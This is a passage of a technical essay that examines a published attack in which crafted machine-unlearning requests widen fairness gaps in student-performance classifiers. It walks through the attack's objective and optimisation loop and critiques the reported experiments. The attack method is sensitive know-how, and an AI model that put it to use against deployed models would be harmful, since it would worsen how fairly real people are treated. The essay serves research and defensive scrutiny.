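FairDebugger, the system presented in *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests Using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2024), is closer still to the attack. It works on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and have no gradients for an influence function to use. It scores a subset by unlearning it from a forest and measuring the bias of the result. The score is the relative change in the size of the bias, so a positive value means that deletion makes the model less fair, whereas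 Gopher's score has the opposite sign.

On the same bank data, Surve and Pradhan found that removing customers with no checking account and no known property, 5.25% of the records, cut the demographic parity gap by 91% without changing accuracy. This shows that the gap can change greatly while accuracy holds, although here again the gap shrank. The evidence is fairly weak, because all five accuracy changes in that table are multiples of about 0.68%, which suggests that each step is one person in a small test set. They also report that for subsets of 5% to 15% of the data, their estimates of a subset's contribution could be off by up to 25% in either direction.

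An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to preserve accuracy while widening the gap, but neither tool optimises fairness and accuracy together. Gopher favours small subsets as a rough way to protect accuracy, and Pradhan and colleagues leave the joint problem to future work. Sattigeri and colleagues tried choosing records that should improve both the gap and the loss, but saw no consistent benefit.

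### A toy example with five records

The table gives invented scores for a training set of five records, A to E. The gap is the difference in true positive rate between men and women, in percentage points. It starts at 3 points in the men's favour. The loss is the model's loss on held-out students, in arbitrary units. Both columns of scores sum to zero, as they would for a fully trained model.

| Record | Change in gap if deleted | Change in loss if deleted | Change in gap minus change in loss |
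|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| B | +4 | +6 | −2 |
| C | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| D | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| E | −5 | −4 | −1 |

Suppose the attacker can have two records deleted. An attacker who considered only the gap would pick A and B, which should widen the gap by 7 points but also raise the loss by 7. The last column would instead lead the attacker to pick A and C, which should widen the gap by 5 points without changing the loss.

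Of the ten possible pairs, six narrow the gap, one leaves it unchanged and three widen it. Only the pair A and C widens it without raising the loss, so an attacker who picked at random would choose that pair one time in ten. The average effect over all ten pairs is zero for both the gap and the loss.

The last column gives the loss the same weight as the gap. If the attacker weights the loss by $\lambda$ instead, record B is worth $4 - 6\lambda$ and record C is worth $2 + \lambda$. B is therefore the better choice if $\lambda$ is below 2/7, which means the attacker cares little about being noticed.

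### When the scores do not add up

So far the effect of deleting a pair has been the sum of its two scores, but this can go wrong even in the toy example. By this sum, deleting D and E moves the gap 9 points towards the women. The gap started at 3 points in the men's favour, so it ends at 6 points in the women's favour, twice its original size. The loss also falls by 6. By the attacker's criteria this pair is better than A and C, even though D and E each had a negative value in the last column. This happens because each score describes a small step from the current model, and the direction that counts as "narrower" reverses once the gap passes through zero.

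The parameters can also move further than the scores predict. For example, suppose a model predicts a single pass rate for a group of ten men, fitted by minimising squared error. Two of the ten passed, so the prediction is 0.20. The influence formula estimates that deleting either of those two records lowers the prediction by 0.08, and that deleting both lowers it by 0.16. Deleting both actually lowers it by 0.20, to zero, because none of the remaining eight men passed. The formula underestimates the change because it uses the Hessian for all ten records, when only eight remain.

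The error can be much larger for a cluster of similar records. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, point out that removing one record from a cluster might barely change a model, while removing all of them would change it a lot. To test how much this matters, they trained logistic regressions on five datasets, removed groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training records, and retrained. They built 1,700 groups for each dataset, many of them chosen to make the estimates as bad as possible.

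The summed scores were often far from the true effects, and usually too small, but they put the groups of records in nearly the right order. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect match. This helps an attacker, who mostly needs the order. However, Koh and colleagues measured effects on predictions and losses, not on gaps between groups. They also constructed counterexamples, so the pattern in their datasets is not guaranteed to hold elsewhere.

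Choosing records is harder when the model is a neural network. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) report in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence estimates match the effect of retraining without a record well for linear models but often poorly for neural networks. Pradhan and colleagues used a second-order formula that accounts for correlations between the removed records, but it still greatly underestimated the effect on bias for a neural network on the Adult dataset.

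### The objective

Qian and colleagues avoid adding up separate scores. Their attacker simulates the unlearning of a whole batch, looks at the model that results, and adjusts the batch. The aim is to find the forget set $\mathcal{D}_u$ that solves

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_u}\; \big[\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}(\theta^u, \mathcal{D}_r) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta^u, \mathcal{D}_r) \,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^u = \mathcal{U}(\theta^*, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}_u).$$

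The training data is $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathcal{D}_r$ is what remains after the deletions. The owner's unlearning method $\mathcal{U}$ turns the trained parameters $\theta^*$ into new ones, $\theta^u$. The fairness loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}$ grows as the model treats the groups less equally, and the training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ grows as the model fits the remaining records less well.

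Choosing which records to have deleted is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another. The outer problem is to choose the requests, and the inner problem is to work out what model the owner will have after fulfilling them. The attacker has to solve the inner problem to judge any set of requests. If the owner retrains from scratch, this takes a complete training run. An approximate unlearning method replaces that run with a formula, so both the attacker and the owner need much less computation.

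The formula also connects this objective to the scores above. With the second-order update, if we ignore the small change in which records the losses cover, the slope of the fairness term as a record enters the forget set is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} g_n,$$

which is the influence score with its sign reversed. With the first-order update, the unlearning rate $\tau$ takes the place of $H^{-1}$. The attacker's first step therefore follows single-record scores, but later steps recompute them for the model as it stands after the simulated deletions.

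$\lambda$ sets how much unfairness the attacker will give up to keep the model's fit. At $\lambda = 0$, the attacker considers only the gap, while at a very large $\lambda$ the attacker would choose requests almost entirely to preserve the fit. Qian and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$ by default, but the two goals don't necessarily count equally at that value because the fairness loss and the training loss are in different units.

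The second term penalizes the attacker very little at first, for the same reason that accuracy barely changes near the best cut-off. If training has converged, the training loss is flat at $\theta^*$, but the fairness loss need not be. The term is also only a penalty, so nothing in the objective caps the damage to accuracy. It measures fit to the training data, whereas an owner would probably check accuracy on a test set.

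### Two ways to measure unfairness

For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}$, Qian and colleagues offer an individual loss and a group loss. Both compare the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. For a pass/fail model we can treat the logit $F(x;\theta)$ as a single number that is positive when the model predicts a pass. Let $\mathcal{S}_1$ and $\mathcal{S}_2$ be the two groups, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ members. The individual loss is

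$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_2} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}_1,\; j \in \mathcal{S}_2} \mathbb{1}[y_i = y_j]\, \big(F(x_i;\theta) - F(x_j;\theta)\big)^2.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[y_i = y_j]$ is 1 if the two students had the same outcome and 0 otherwise, so the loss sums the squared score differences over every pair of one man and one woman who both passed or both failed.

The group loss squares the sum and not each difference:

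$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = \Big( \frac{1}{n_1 n_2} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}_1,\; j \in \mathcal{S}_2} \mathbb{1}[y_i = y_j]\, \big(F(x_i;\theta) - F(x_j;\theta)\big) \Big)^2$$

The formula in the paper by Qian and colleagues differs from this one because it puts norm bars around each difference. The bars look like a mistake, since they make every term positive and so prevent one difference from offsetting another. According to the accompanying text, one student's difference can compensate for another's in the group loss. Qian and colleagues cite *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017), where the group penalty sums signed differences, as the formula above does.

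For example, if two men who passed have logits of 3 and 1, and two women who passed have logits of 1 and 3, the four differences between the men and women are 2, 0, 0 and −2. The individual loss is 2 because some pairs of similar students get different scores. The signed group loss is 0 because the men and women have the same average, but with the norm bars it would be 1. An attacker using the paper's formula would therefore have a different objective from one using its description, and the text doesn't make clear which version the experiments used.

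Grouping the pairs by outcome gives a clearer view of the signed version. Let $n_{1y}$ be the number of students in the first group with outcome $y$ and $\bar F_{1y}$ their average logit, and likewise for the second group. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = \Big( \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \frac{n_{1y}\, n_{2y}}{n_1 n_2}\, \big(\bar F_{1y} - \bar F_{2y}\big) \Big)^2.$$

In the group loss, the difference between groups among students who passed can cancel the difference among students who failed, which cannot happen in AEOD. The group loss could therefore be close to zero for the university's model, even though its AEOD was 0.12. An attacker who maximises the group loss will tend towards a model that scores one group higher, whether or not its members passed.

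Both losses also differ from AEOD because they depend on logits rather than final predictions. If a model moves a passing man's logit from 5 to 8, either loss increases, but the prediction about him doesn't change, so AEOD stays the same. Success on the attacker's objective therefore doesn't guarantee a wider gap in actual decisions, so the experiments have to measure AEOD separately.

### Whole and partial unlearning

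In whole unlearning, the attacker starts with $P$ target records and decides whether to request each one's deletion. Qian and colleagues write this choice as $w_p$, which is 1 for deleting the record and 0 for keeping it. With 100 target records, there are more than $10^{30}$ possible batches, too many to try. They therefore let each $w_p$ take any value from 0 to 1, which allows the attacker to use gradient-based optimization. A value of 0.4 means unlearning 40% of the record's influence.

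*On the Cause of Unfairness* (Yao and Liu, 2023) uses almost the same method to diagnose bias. It assigns weights between 0 and 1 to a set of training records, then estimates the effect on fairness by putting the weighted sum of their gradients into the influence formula.

A deletion request must either include a record or leave it out, but the published algorithm ends with $w_p$ values that can be fractional and has no step for rounding them to 0 or 1. This matters little for a logistic regression with the first-order update and the signed group loss over a fixed set of students. The parameters are then linear in the $w_p$ and the logits are linear in the parameters, so the loss is the square of a linear function, which always has a maximum where every $w_p$ is 0 or 1. The training loss works against this and can favour values in between, and the argument doesn't apply to neural networks.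 In either case, rounding could weaken the attack.

In partial unlearning, the attacker asks for changes to the records. The owner replaces each target record $x_p$ with $x_p - \delta_p$ and keeps the outcome $y_p$ as it was. The constraint $\|\delta_p\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ means that no feature may change by more than $\epsilon$. Yao and Liu give the matching influence estimate for replacing a record $z$ with an altered version $\tilde z$, which uses the difference between the two gradients:

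$$-\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{fair}}(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \big(\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta) - \nabla \ell(\tilde z;\hat\theta)\big)$$

They define influence as the old unfairness minus the new, so a negative value here means that the change makes the model less fair.

Pradhan and colleagues had already searched for changes of this kind to reduce bias. In the Adult data, changing the marital status of divorced, separated or widowed people aged 45 and over to "married" reduced bias by 13.8%, slightly more than the 13.3% from deleting their records.

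After each step, their method moves the altered record to the nearest one with valid values, so a marital status is always a real marital status. The attack doesn't do this and limits only the size of the change. In the Open University data, features run from 0 to 1, and several, such as gender and disability, can only be 0 or 1. With a small $\epsilon$, any change to one of these features produces a value that no student record could contain, such as a disability status of 0.07. An owner who checked incoming corrections against the list of permitted values would reject such a change.

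### The search

The same loop covers both kinds of request:

1. Start from random values of $w_p$ or $\delta_p$.
2. Simulate the owner's unlearning method on those requests to get $\theta^u$.
3. Compute the fairness loss minus $\lambda$ times the training loss on the remaining data.
4. Find the gradient of this objective with respect to each $w_p$ or $\delta_p$, and move the values in the direction that raises it.
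5. Project any value that has left its allowed range back to the nearest limit, which is 0 or 1 for $w_p$ and $-\epsilon$ or $\epsilon$ for each entry of $\delta_p$.
6. After $M$ rounds of steps 2 to 5, start again from new random values. After $R$ starts, keep the requests with the highest objective.

By default $M$ is 30 and $R$ is 4, so one attack simulates unlearning 120 times. With the first-order update, each simulation is a sum of gradients. SISA instead retrains its shards and combines their predictions by majority vote, which has no useful gradient. The published algorithm has no separate procedure for SISA.

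The restarts are there because the attacker is maximising a convex loss, which can have several local maxima within a limited range. Qian and colleagues chose convex fairness losses and say that this makes the problem easier to solve, but convexity helps with minimising a loss, as Berk and colleagues do when they train fair models, because any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum.

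A search that maximises the group loss can stop at the lower of two peaks. Suppose the average difference in logits is 0.1 in the men's favour, and the available deletions can shift it by up to 0.3 further towards the men or up to 0.6 towards the women. The loss is the square of the difference, so its two peaks are $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and $(-0.5)^2 = 0.25$. A search that starts from the current model moves towards 0.16 and misses the higher peak, because shifting the difference towards the women would at first lower the loss. Random starting points give the search a chance to begin on the side with the higher peak. The attack can therefore end up harming the group that the original model favoured. An attacker who wanted to harm a particular group would need a loss that keeps the sign of the difference.

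### What the attacker has to know

The white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters but also needs the training data, because both losses in the objective are computed over the whole remaining training set. The attacker needs the features and outcome of every other student, plus each student's sensitive attribute for the fairness loss. For the Open University data, that means the records of thousands of people. The attacker also has to know which unlearning method the owner uses and its settings, such as the unlearning rate.

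An attacker posing as an ordinary data subject is unlikely to have the whole training set and the model's parameters, as the white-box setting assumes. A student who asks for deletion knows one record, and even a large group of cooperating students would know only their own. Someone with white-box access is more likely to be an employee, a contractor or an intruder. The white-box results are best read as an estimate of how much damage the best-informed attacker could do, and Qian and colleagues justify the setting in similar terms.

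The black-box attacker runs the same search against surrogate models, using an unlearning method that stands in for the owner's. Qian and colleagues argue that the resulting requests might also work on the real model because attacks designed for one model often carry over to another. They add that unfairness comes partly from the data, so any model trained on that data would share some of that unfairness.

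An attacker who uses surrogates doesn't need to know the model's architecture, parameters or unlearning method, but still needs records to train the surrogates on and the full training set as input to the search. Qian and colleagues do not describe a separate source of data for the surrogates, and their black-box tests vary only the type of model and the unlearning method. "Black-box" here means that the attacker can't see the model but may well have the data. An attacker with access to neither would have to train surrogates on records from similar students, and the scores would then depend on how closely those students resembled the ones in the training set.

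## What did the experiments on student data find?

Qian and colleagues attacked nine models, made by training three kinds of model on each of three sets of student records. In the examples they single out, the attack roughly tripled the gap between men and women, while deleting random records barely changed it. Their evidence that accuracy holds is weaker, because four of the nine models lost about 4 to 7 points of accuracy when the attack deleted whole records.

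### The data and the models

The largest dataset is the Open University Learning Analytics Dataset (OULAD), which covers seven courses from 2013 and 2014, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). Qian and colleagues removed incomplete records from the original 32,593 and kept 21,562 students, with eight features such as age, previous education and the number of clicks on course material. The models predict whether a student passes.

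The Student Performance dataset has 649 records from two Portuguese secondary schools. Its official source is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Student Performance* (2014). The models predict whether a pupil's final grade is high or low. Qian and colleagues count grades above 10 as high and grades below 10 as low, but don't assign 10 itself to either class.

The smallest dataset, xAPI-Edu-Data, covers 480 students from an online learning system, with results classed as low, middle or high. AEOD requires two outcomes, and Qian and colleagues do not explain how they merged the three levels. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) uses the same data and compares low with the other two levels combined.

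On each dataset, Qian and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, and a network with two such layers. These models are tiny by current standards: with OULAD's eight features, the larger network has about 11,000 parameters.

The researchers compared the attack on whole records with three kinds of random deletion: from all students, from the minority group only and from the majority group only. They compared partial unlearning, where the attacker changes values inside records, with random changes. They ran every experiment ten times.

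The published accuracies imply that 30% of each small dataset went into the test set. For Student Performance, that is 195 of 649 students, so ten runs produce 1,950 predictions and the average accuracy must be a multiple of 1/1,950. All six Student Performance accuracies from before the attack and after whole unlearning fit this, but they would not all fit a test set of 20% or 25%. For xAPI-Edu-Data, five of the six corresponding accuracies fit a 30% test set of 144 students.

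### How far the gap widened

Qian and colleagues report the effect on fairness as an AEOD increment ratio. Their results make sense only if this is the increase in AEOD divided by its starting value:

$$\text{increment ratio} = \frac{\text{AEOD}_{\text{after}} - \text{AEOD}_{\text{before}}}{\text{AEOD}_{\text{before}}}$$

The reported values of about 2 cannot be plain differences in AEOD, because AEOD never exceeds 1. If they were ratios of AEOD after the attack to AEOD before it, the random deletions, which scored below 0.1, would have reduced the gap by more than 90%.

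For the logistic regression on Student Performance, whole unlearning raised the AEOD for gender from 0.036 to about 0.11, an increase of about 2.1 times the starting value. Random deletions added less than 0.004, or under 0.1 times the starting value. Deleting at random within one gender widened the gap no more than deleting at random from everyone, so the attack's advantage must come from which individuals it picks.

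Partial unlearning on OULAD produced the largest absolute gap. With a budget of 20%, which appears to be the share of training records that the attacker may change, the logistic regression had a ratio of about 2.0, which means its AEOD rose from 0.108 to about 0.32. On average, the true positive and false positive rates of men and women then differed by about 32 percentage points.

These conversions are approximate. For the logistic regression on Student Performance, the standard error of the starting AEOD over ten runs is 0.010, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.032 between runs, nearly as large as the average gap. If Qian and colleagues computed a ratio for each run and then averaged the ratios, runs that started close to zero would count heavily. Suppose the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.05 in one run and from 0.06 to 0.12 in another. The ratios of the increase to the starting gap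 are 4 and 1, which average 2.5, but the average gap has increased by only 1.4 times its starting value.

A budget of 20% also requires a very large number of requests. If OULAD was split like the other datasets, its training set has about 15,000 students and the attacker changes the records of about 3,000 of them. Most of the organisations that European regulators questioned received fewer than ten erasure requests a year. The size of each change also matters, but the listed default settings don't include $\epsilon$, the limit on how far the attacker can move a value.

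Part of the contrast with random deletion comes from the unlearning method. Most of the experiments use the first-order update, which adds back 0.00002 times each deleted record's gradient. On Student Performance, each record contributed roughly 0.0004 times its gradient during training, so the update reverses about 5% of that contribution. On OULAD, where the learning rate was ten times higher, it reverses about 0.5%. At these rates, deleting a random batch hardly moves the model because the records' gradients mostly cancel, but an attacker can choose records whose gradients all push the same way.

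Random deletion is also a weak comparison. An attacker could score each record once with an influence function, as Sattigeri and colleagues do to repair models, and request deletion of the records with the most harmful scores. Qian and colleagues did not test this simpler attack, so their results show that the choice of records matters, but not that the 120 rounds of simulated unlearning improve the attack.

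### Did accuracy hold?

Qian and colleagues conclude that the attack maintains test performance and sometimes improves it. They report accuracy before and after the attack in separate tables, which makes the changes hard to see, so the figures are combined here, in percent.

| Dataset | Model | Before | Whole unlearning | Partial, 5% budget | Partial, 15% budget | Partial, 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
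| OULAD | Logistic regression | 74.92 | 77.97 | 76.92 | 78.63 | 77.00 |
| OULAD | One-layer network | 84.64 | 78.74 | 83.30 | 79.30 | 74.65 |
| OULAD | Two-layer network | 84.74 | 80.29 | 84.39 | 82.91 | 80.89 |
| Student Performance | Logistic regression | 91.49 | 90.05 | 91.58 | 91.35 | 91.50 |
| Student Performance | One-layer network | 92.51 | 91.08 | 91.94 | 91.65 | 91.28 |
| Student Performance | Two-layer network | 91.03 | 91.28 | 91.79 | 91.35 | 91.57 |
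| xAPI-Edu-Data | Logistic regression | 82.64 | 75.97 | 76.92 | 76.83 | 77.00 |
| xAPI-Edu-Data | One-layer network | 84.58 | 80.83 | 83.30 | 79.60 | 74.65 |
| xAPI-Edu-Data | Two-layer network | 82.29 | 81.08 | 84.12 | 84.02 | 83.43 |

The claim is right for Student Performance, where every accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points. But this dataset is an easy test. Its features include each pupil's grades from the first two periods of the school year, which correlate strongly with the final grade, according to OpenML, a site for sharing datasets. A model that has these grades can lose a lot of other information and still predict most outcomes correctly. If a grade of 10 counts as a pass, the dataset has 5.49 passes for every fail, so a model that predicted a pass for everyone would be right 84.6% of the time.

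The other two datasets don't support the claim that accuracy holds. After whole unlearning, the one-layer network on OULAD lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy, which would be about 380 more wrong predictions on a test set of 6,469 students. The two-layer network lost 4.5 points. On xAPI-Edu-Data, the logistic regression lost 6.7 points and the one-layer network lost 3.8. An attacker who wants to stay hidden could raise $\lambda$, the weight on preserving the model's fit, but Qian and colleagues do not report how changing it affects the gap between groups or the accuracy.

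Some of the partial-unlearning figures also look like copying errors. At budgets of 5% and 25%, the logistic regression and the one-layer network have the same accuracies and standard errors on OULAD as on xAPI-Edu-Data. At 15%, the standard errors match, and the accuracies differ by one digit (79.30 and 79.60) or by two swapped digits (78.63 and 76.83). Two datasets with 21,562 and 480 students would not produce these matches by chance.

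It is hard to tell which dataset the duplicated accuracies belong to. Three of the four cannot be averages of ten runs on 144 students, which suggests that they come from OULAD. But the two-layer network's partial-unlearning accuracies on xAPI-Edu-Data, which are not duplicated, cannot be such averages either, so Qian and colleagues may have run or averaged those experiments differently.

The one-layer network's accuracy fell to 74.65%, a loss of about 10 points whichever dataset the figure came from, since the network started at 84.64% on OULAD and 84.58% on xAPI-Edu-Data. The uncertainty about datasets matters most for the logistic regression on OULAD, whose AEOD of 0.32 is the largest gap reported. That result used a budget of 20%, and the nearest accuracy figures, for budgets of 15% and 25%, are both among those whose dataset is in doubt. If they came from OULAD, accuracy rose by 2 to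 4 points as the gap tripled. If they came from xAPI-Edu-Data, no accuracy was reported for OULAD near the 20% budget.

The logistic regression on OULAD also improved by 3 points under whole unlearning, and this figure is not duplicated elsewhere. It is odd for an attack to improve a model. If a classifier with 75% accuracy already used the best cut-off for each group, shifting the two cut-offs in opposite directions to open a gap of 0.32 would lower its accuracy by about 3 points, assuming bell-shaped scores and equal numbers of passes and fails.

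The most likely explanation is that training had not finished. The attacker's objective rewards a lower training loss, so if the model has not reached its best fit, requests that lower the loss can also act as extra training. The settings for the smaller datasets support this explanation. Student Performance has about 454 training records and uses batches of 256, which gives two steps per pass and only 200 small steps in 100 passes. If the model were fully trained, the attacker would be less able to widen the gap without lowering accuracy. Repeating the attack on models trained until their loss stopped falling would show whether this explanation is right.

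### How many students does the gap depend on?

AEOD averages differences between rates, and in a small test set some of those rates come from very few students. Qian and colleagues do not report how many passing and failing students of each gender they tested, so estimating those numbers requires assumptions. If a grade of 10 counts as a pass, about 165 of the 195 test students in Student Performance passed and 30 failed. If half of each group are girls, the false positive rate for each gender comes from only about 15 students.

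If the model changes its prediction for one of those 15, that gender's false positive rate moves by 1/15, or 0.067, and AEOD moves by 0.033. The increase from 0.036 to 0.11 therefore corresponds to two or three pupils. Accuracy in the same experiment fell by 1.44 points, which is also about three pupils out of 195. The whole result could come from the model wrongly predicting that two or three more failing boys, or two or three more failing girls, will pass.

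Chance alone can produce gaps of this size. If a model treated boys and girls identically, had an accuracy of 91.5%, and split its errors equally between pupils who passed and pupils who failed, its AEOD would average about 0.08 on random test sets with these numbers. That is more than twice the starting gap that Qian and colleagues measured. The AEOD would exceed 0.11 about one time in five.

The same pupils are in the test before and after the attack, so sampling error matters less for the change than for the level. The attack did change predictions about those pupils, but it is uncertain how far the result carries over to others. A count of two or three pupils has a sampling error of about 1.5, so the increase of 0.076 has an error of roughly 0.05. The true effect could be much smaller or much larger than a tripling. Counting grades of 10 as fails increases the number of failing pupils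 and reduces the error.

Repeating the experiment ten times doesn't solve this problem, because the runs seem to have used the same test pupils. If each run had used a new random test set of 195 pupils, accuracy would have varied by nearly 2 points between runs. The standard error reported for the logistic regression, 0.17 points, implies that accuracy varied by only about 0.5 points, or one pupil. The standard errors therefore reflect chance in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, and capture little of the uncertainty from the choice of test pupils.

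The same caution applies to xAPI-Edu-Data, where the models' AEOD started at only 0.04 to 0.05. If a quarter of the 144 test students are in the low class and the genders are balanced, one changed prediction about a low-scoring student moves AEOD by 0.028.

OULAD is large enough to avoid the problem. If its 6,469 test students were spread evenly over the four combinations of gender and outcome, the sampling error of AEOD would be about 0.01. An uneven spread would make the error somewhat larger, but the rise in AEOD from 0.11 to 0.32 is still far more than chance would explain. The OULAD result is therefore the best statistical evidence that the attack works, even though it relies on changed records and lacks a reliable accuracy figure.

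### Other unlearning methods, groups and losses

The wider gap could have been a side effect of the first-order update, so Qian and colleagues also attacked Student Performance with whole unlearning under the second-order update, Unrolling SGD and SISA. The gap grew under all three. The SISA result matters most because SISA retrains the affected parts of the system without the deleted records, so an owner who switched from approximate to exact unlearning would not necessarily be safe. However, the dataset has only 649 students, so a few predictions can produce a large ratio.

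Qian and colleagues also widened the gaps for poverty and disability on OULAD, using partial unlearning with a 20% budget. They measured poverty by dividing students into two groups according to how deprived their home area is. They give starting AEODs only for gender, so readers can't tell from the ratios how large the poverty and disability gaps became.

The experiments on xAPI-Edu-Data compared the two fairness losses that the attacker can maximise. The individual loss, which adds up squared differences between pairs of students, raised AEOD, but the group loss raised it more. This makes sense because the individual loss also grows when scores become more spread out within each gender, which need not affect the difference between the groups' error rates. The result also means an attacker can do some damage without targeting the exact measure an owner uses.

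### Attacks through surrogate models

Qian and colleagues ran the black-box tests on OULAD, using partial unlearning with a 20% budget. They computed requests on one kind of model and sent them to another. Requests designed for the logistic regression produced increment ratios of about 1.14 on the one-layer network and 1.19 on the two-layer network.

AEOD rose from 0.056 to about 0.12 on the first network and from 0.045 to about 0.10 on the second, more than doubling on both. The same budget added about 0.21 on the logistic regression itself, so the absolute increases on the networks were less than a third as large. Judged by ratios, the attack appears to keep more than half its strength, because the networks started with smaller gaps.

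Requests also transferred between unlearning methods. On Student Performance, a batch designed for the first-order update, the second-order update or SISA widened the gap when the owner used one of the other two. Qian and colleagues attribute this to models learning similar decision boundaries from the same data.

These tests do not include an attacker who has data only from similar students, and Qian and colleagues do not report the attacked targets' accuracy. That accuracy could fall if the surrogate and target differ, because the penalty on training loss protects only the surrogate's fit.

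### What remains untested

Qian and colleagues did not simulate an owner who tries to detect an attack, for example by comparing error rates by group or screening incoming requests. Each attack was a single optimised batch of requests, so the experiments did not cover an attacker who spreads requests over months and adjusts them as the model changes. No model had more than a few tens of thousands of parameters.

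The experiments also did not include attacks on models trained with fairness constraints, which an owner worried about bias might well use. Such constraints can depend on the deleted records. *GUIC* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a lender with three similar loan applicants. Without constraints, the lender's model would charge them 5%, 7% and 9% interest. During training, the lender adds a penalty for treating similar people differently, and all three rates become 7%. The second applicant then asks for deletion. This removes two of the three pairs of applicants that the penalty compared, and the other applicants' rates move to 6% and 8%.

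Wang and colleagues study genuine unlearning requests in models that learn from networks of connected people, and they measure fairness between similar individuals, not between groups. But their example suggests that an attacker could target a constrained model by deleting the records that hold the most constraints in place. Whether this works better than attacking an ordinary model is an open question.

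As of December 2026, nobody appears to have replicated the student experiments. The website of Huai, one of the researchers behind them, lists later work on unlearning, including a 2025 tutorial on security and privacy and a 2026 benchmark of privacy vulnerabilities in large language models. Neither title concerns fairness. Orsingher and colleagues and Haruna and colleagues also worked on unlearning and fairness in 2026, but they chose what to forget by demographic group and did not optimise the choice to cause harm.

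The closest independent test is by Cianfarani and Cohen, who ask how much damage a person or group could do by choosing which records a model must forget. The most powerful requester they consider knows the full training set, sees the updated model after each deletion and can request only a fixed number of deletions. Finding the most damaging set of records is intractable in the worst case, so they rank records by Shapley value, a game-theory measure of each record's average contribution across many possible training sets.

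In their image-classification experiments, deletions chosen this way clearly did more damage than random ones. This supports the basic premise of the student study, with different data and a different way of choosing records. But they measured damage as overall error, which an attacker on fairness tries to leave unchanged. Their definition of a requester's success works with any numerical measure of a model, so the same experiment could use AEOD instead of error.

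## Does the order or timing of requests matter?

If the owner retrains from scratch after every request, the final model depends only on which records are gone. An attacker who wants to remove 300 particular records from the university's training set can send all the requests in one day or 30 a month for ten months, in any order, and the last retraining run will use the same remaining records. Order still affects what happens in between, because the university uses each intermediate model on students until the next one replaces it, so sending the most harmful requests first keeps the gap wide for longer.

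Cianfarani and Cohen prove a general version of this. Under retraining, an attacker who knows the whole training set and makes a fixed number of deletions gains nothing, on average, from seeing the intermediate models. The best set of records to delete is the one whose deletion does the most expected damage after the final retraining run, and the attacker can work that out at the start. The proof holds for any measure of a model, so it covers AEOD as well as error, but it assumes unlimited computing power, which matters in practice.

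The theorem fixes the number of deletions, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses when to stop. Retraining is random, and in the student experiments the AEOD of one logistic regression had a standard deviation of about 0.032 between runs. An attacker who could see the gap after each run could stop sending requests when it happened to be large. If AEOD is normally distributed, an attacker with ten chances and a good stopping rule could expect to leave the gap about 0.04 above its average, even if the deletions themselves had no effect. The next genuine request would trigger another run and probably undo the increase.

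### Requests that respond to the model

SISA, which retrains only the affected shards, counts as exact unlearning only if nobody chooses requests by looking at the model. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) call requests adaptive if they depend on what the model owner has published so far. SISA assigns records to shards at random during setup and keeps that assignment. The model's predictions reveal something about the assignment, so an attacker can request deletions until the shards no longer resemble a fresh random split.

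In one toy example, the training data contains two copies of every record and is split at random into three shards. Each shard's model memorises the records it has seen and gives a dummy answer for the rest. The majority vote is right about a record only if its two copies are in different shards, which happens for about two-thirds of the records. If the attacker deletes every record that the vote gets right, the vote is wrong on all the records that remain. Retraining with a new random split would bring accuracy back to about two-thirds.

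The same method would work against one group. If the attacker deletes only the records of men whom the vote classifies correctly, the model is wrong about every remaining man and still right about two-thirds of the women. With equal numbers of men and women at the start, accuracy on the remaining records falls from 67% to 50%, a drop that would expose this crude version of the attack.

Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA on three image datasets, with the shard models public. They guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it, then deleted the images that seemed to belong to half of the shards. The models for those shards were less accurate than the others in more than 50% of cases, whereas retraining would give 50%. Gupta and colleagues did not measure gaps between groups. Methods that make no random choices, or make them only after a request arrives,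 do not have this weakness.

Watching the model could also give the attacker data they lack. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published median. If five students score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, the median is 60. When the student with 80 leaves, the owner publishes the lower of the two middle scores, 50, which reveals the score of a student who made no request. For one specially constructed task, the paper proves that an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting those records one at a time. The white-box attack on student data requires everyone's records, so a leak like this would help. However, nobody appears to have shown a leak from an ordinary classifier large enough for that attack.

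### Why approximate updates can depend on order

An approximate update starts from the current model, so any error left by one request carries over to the next. The earlier example of ten men, two of whom passed, shows the effect. The model predicts a single pass rate, which starts at 0.20. One man who passed and one who failed ask for deletion. The owner applies the second-order update, using a Hessian (the measure of the loss's curvature) computed once for all ten records. For each deletion, the update subtracts that man's outcome from the current prediction and adds a tenth of the result to the prediction.

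| How the owner handles the two requests | Predicted pass rate |
|---|---|
| Deletes the man who passed, then the man who failed | 0.20 → 0.12 → 0.132 |
| Deletes the man who failed, then the man who passed | 0.20 → 0.22 → 0.142 |
| Deletes both in one update | 0.20 → 0.140 |
| Retrains on the remaining eight | 0.125 |

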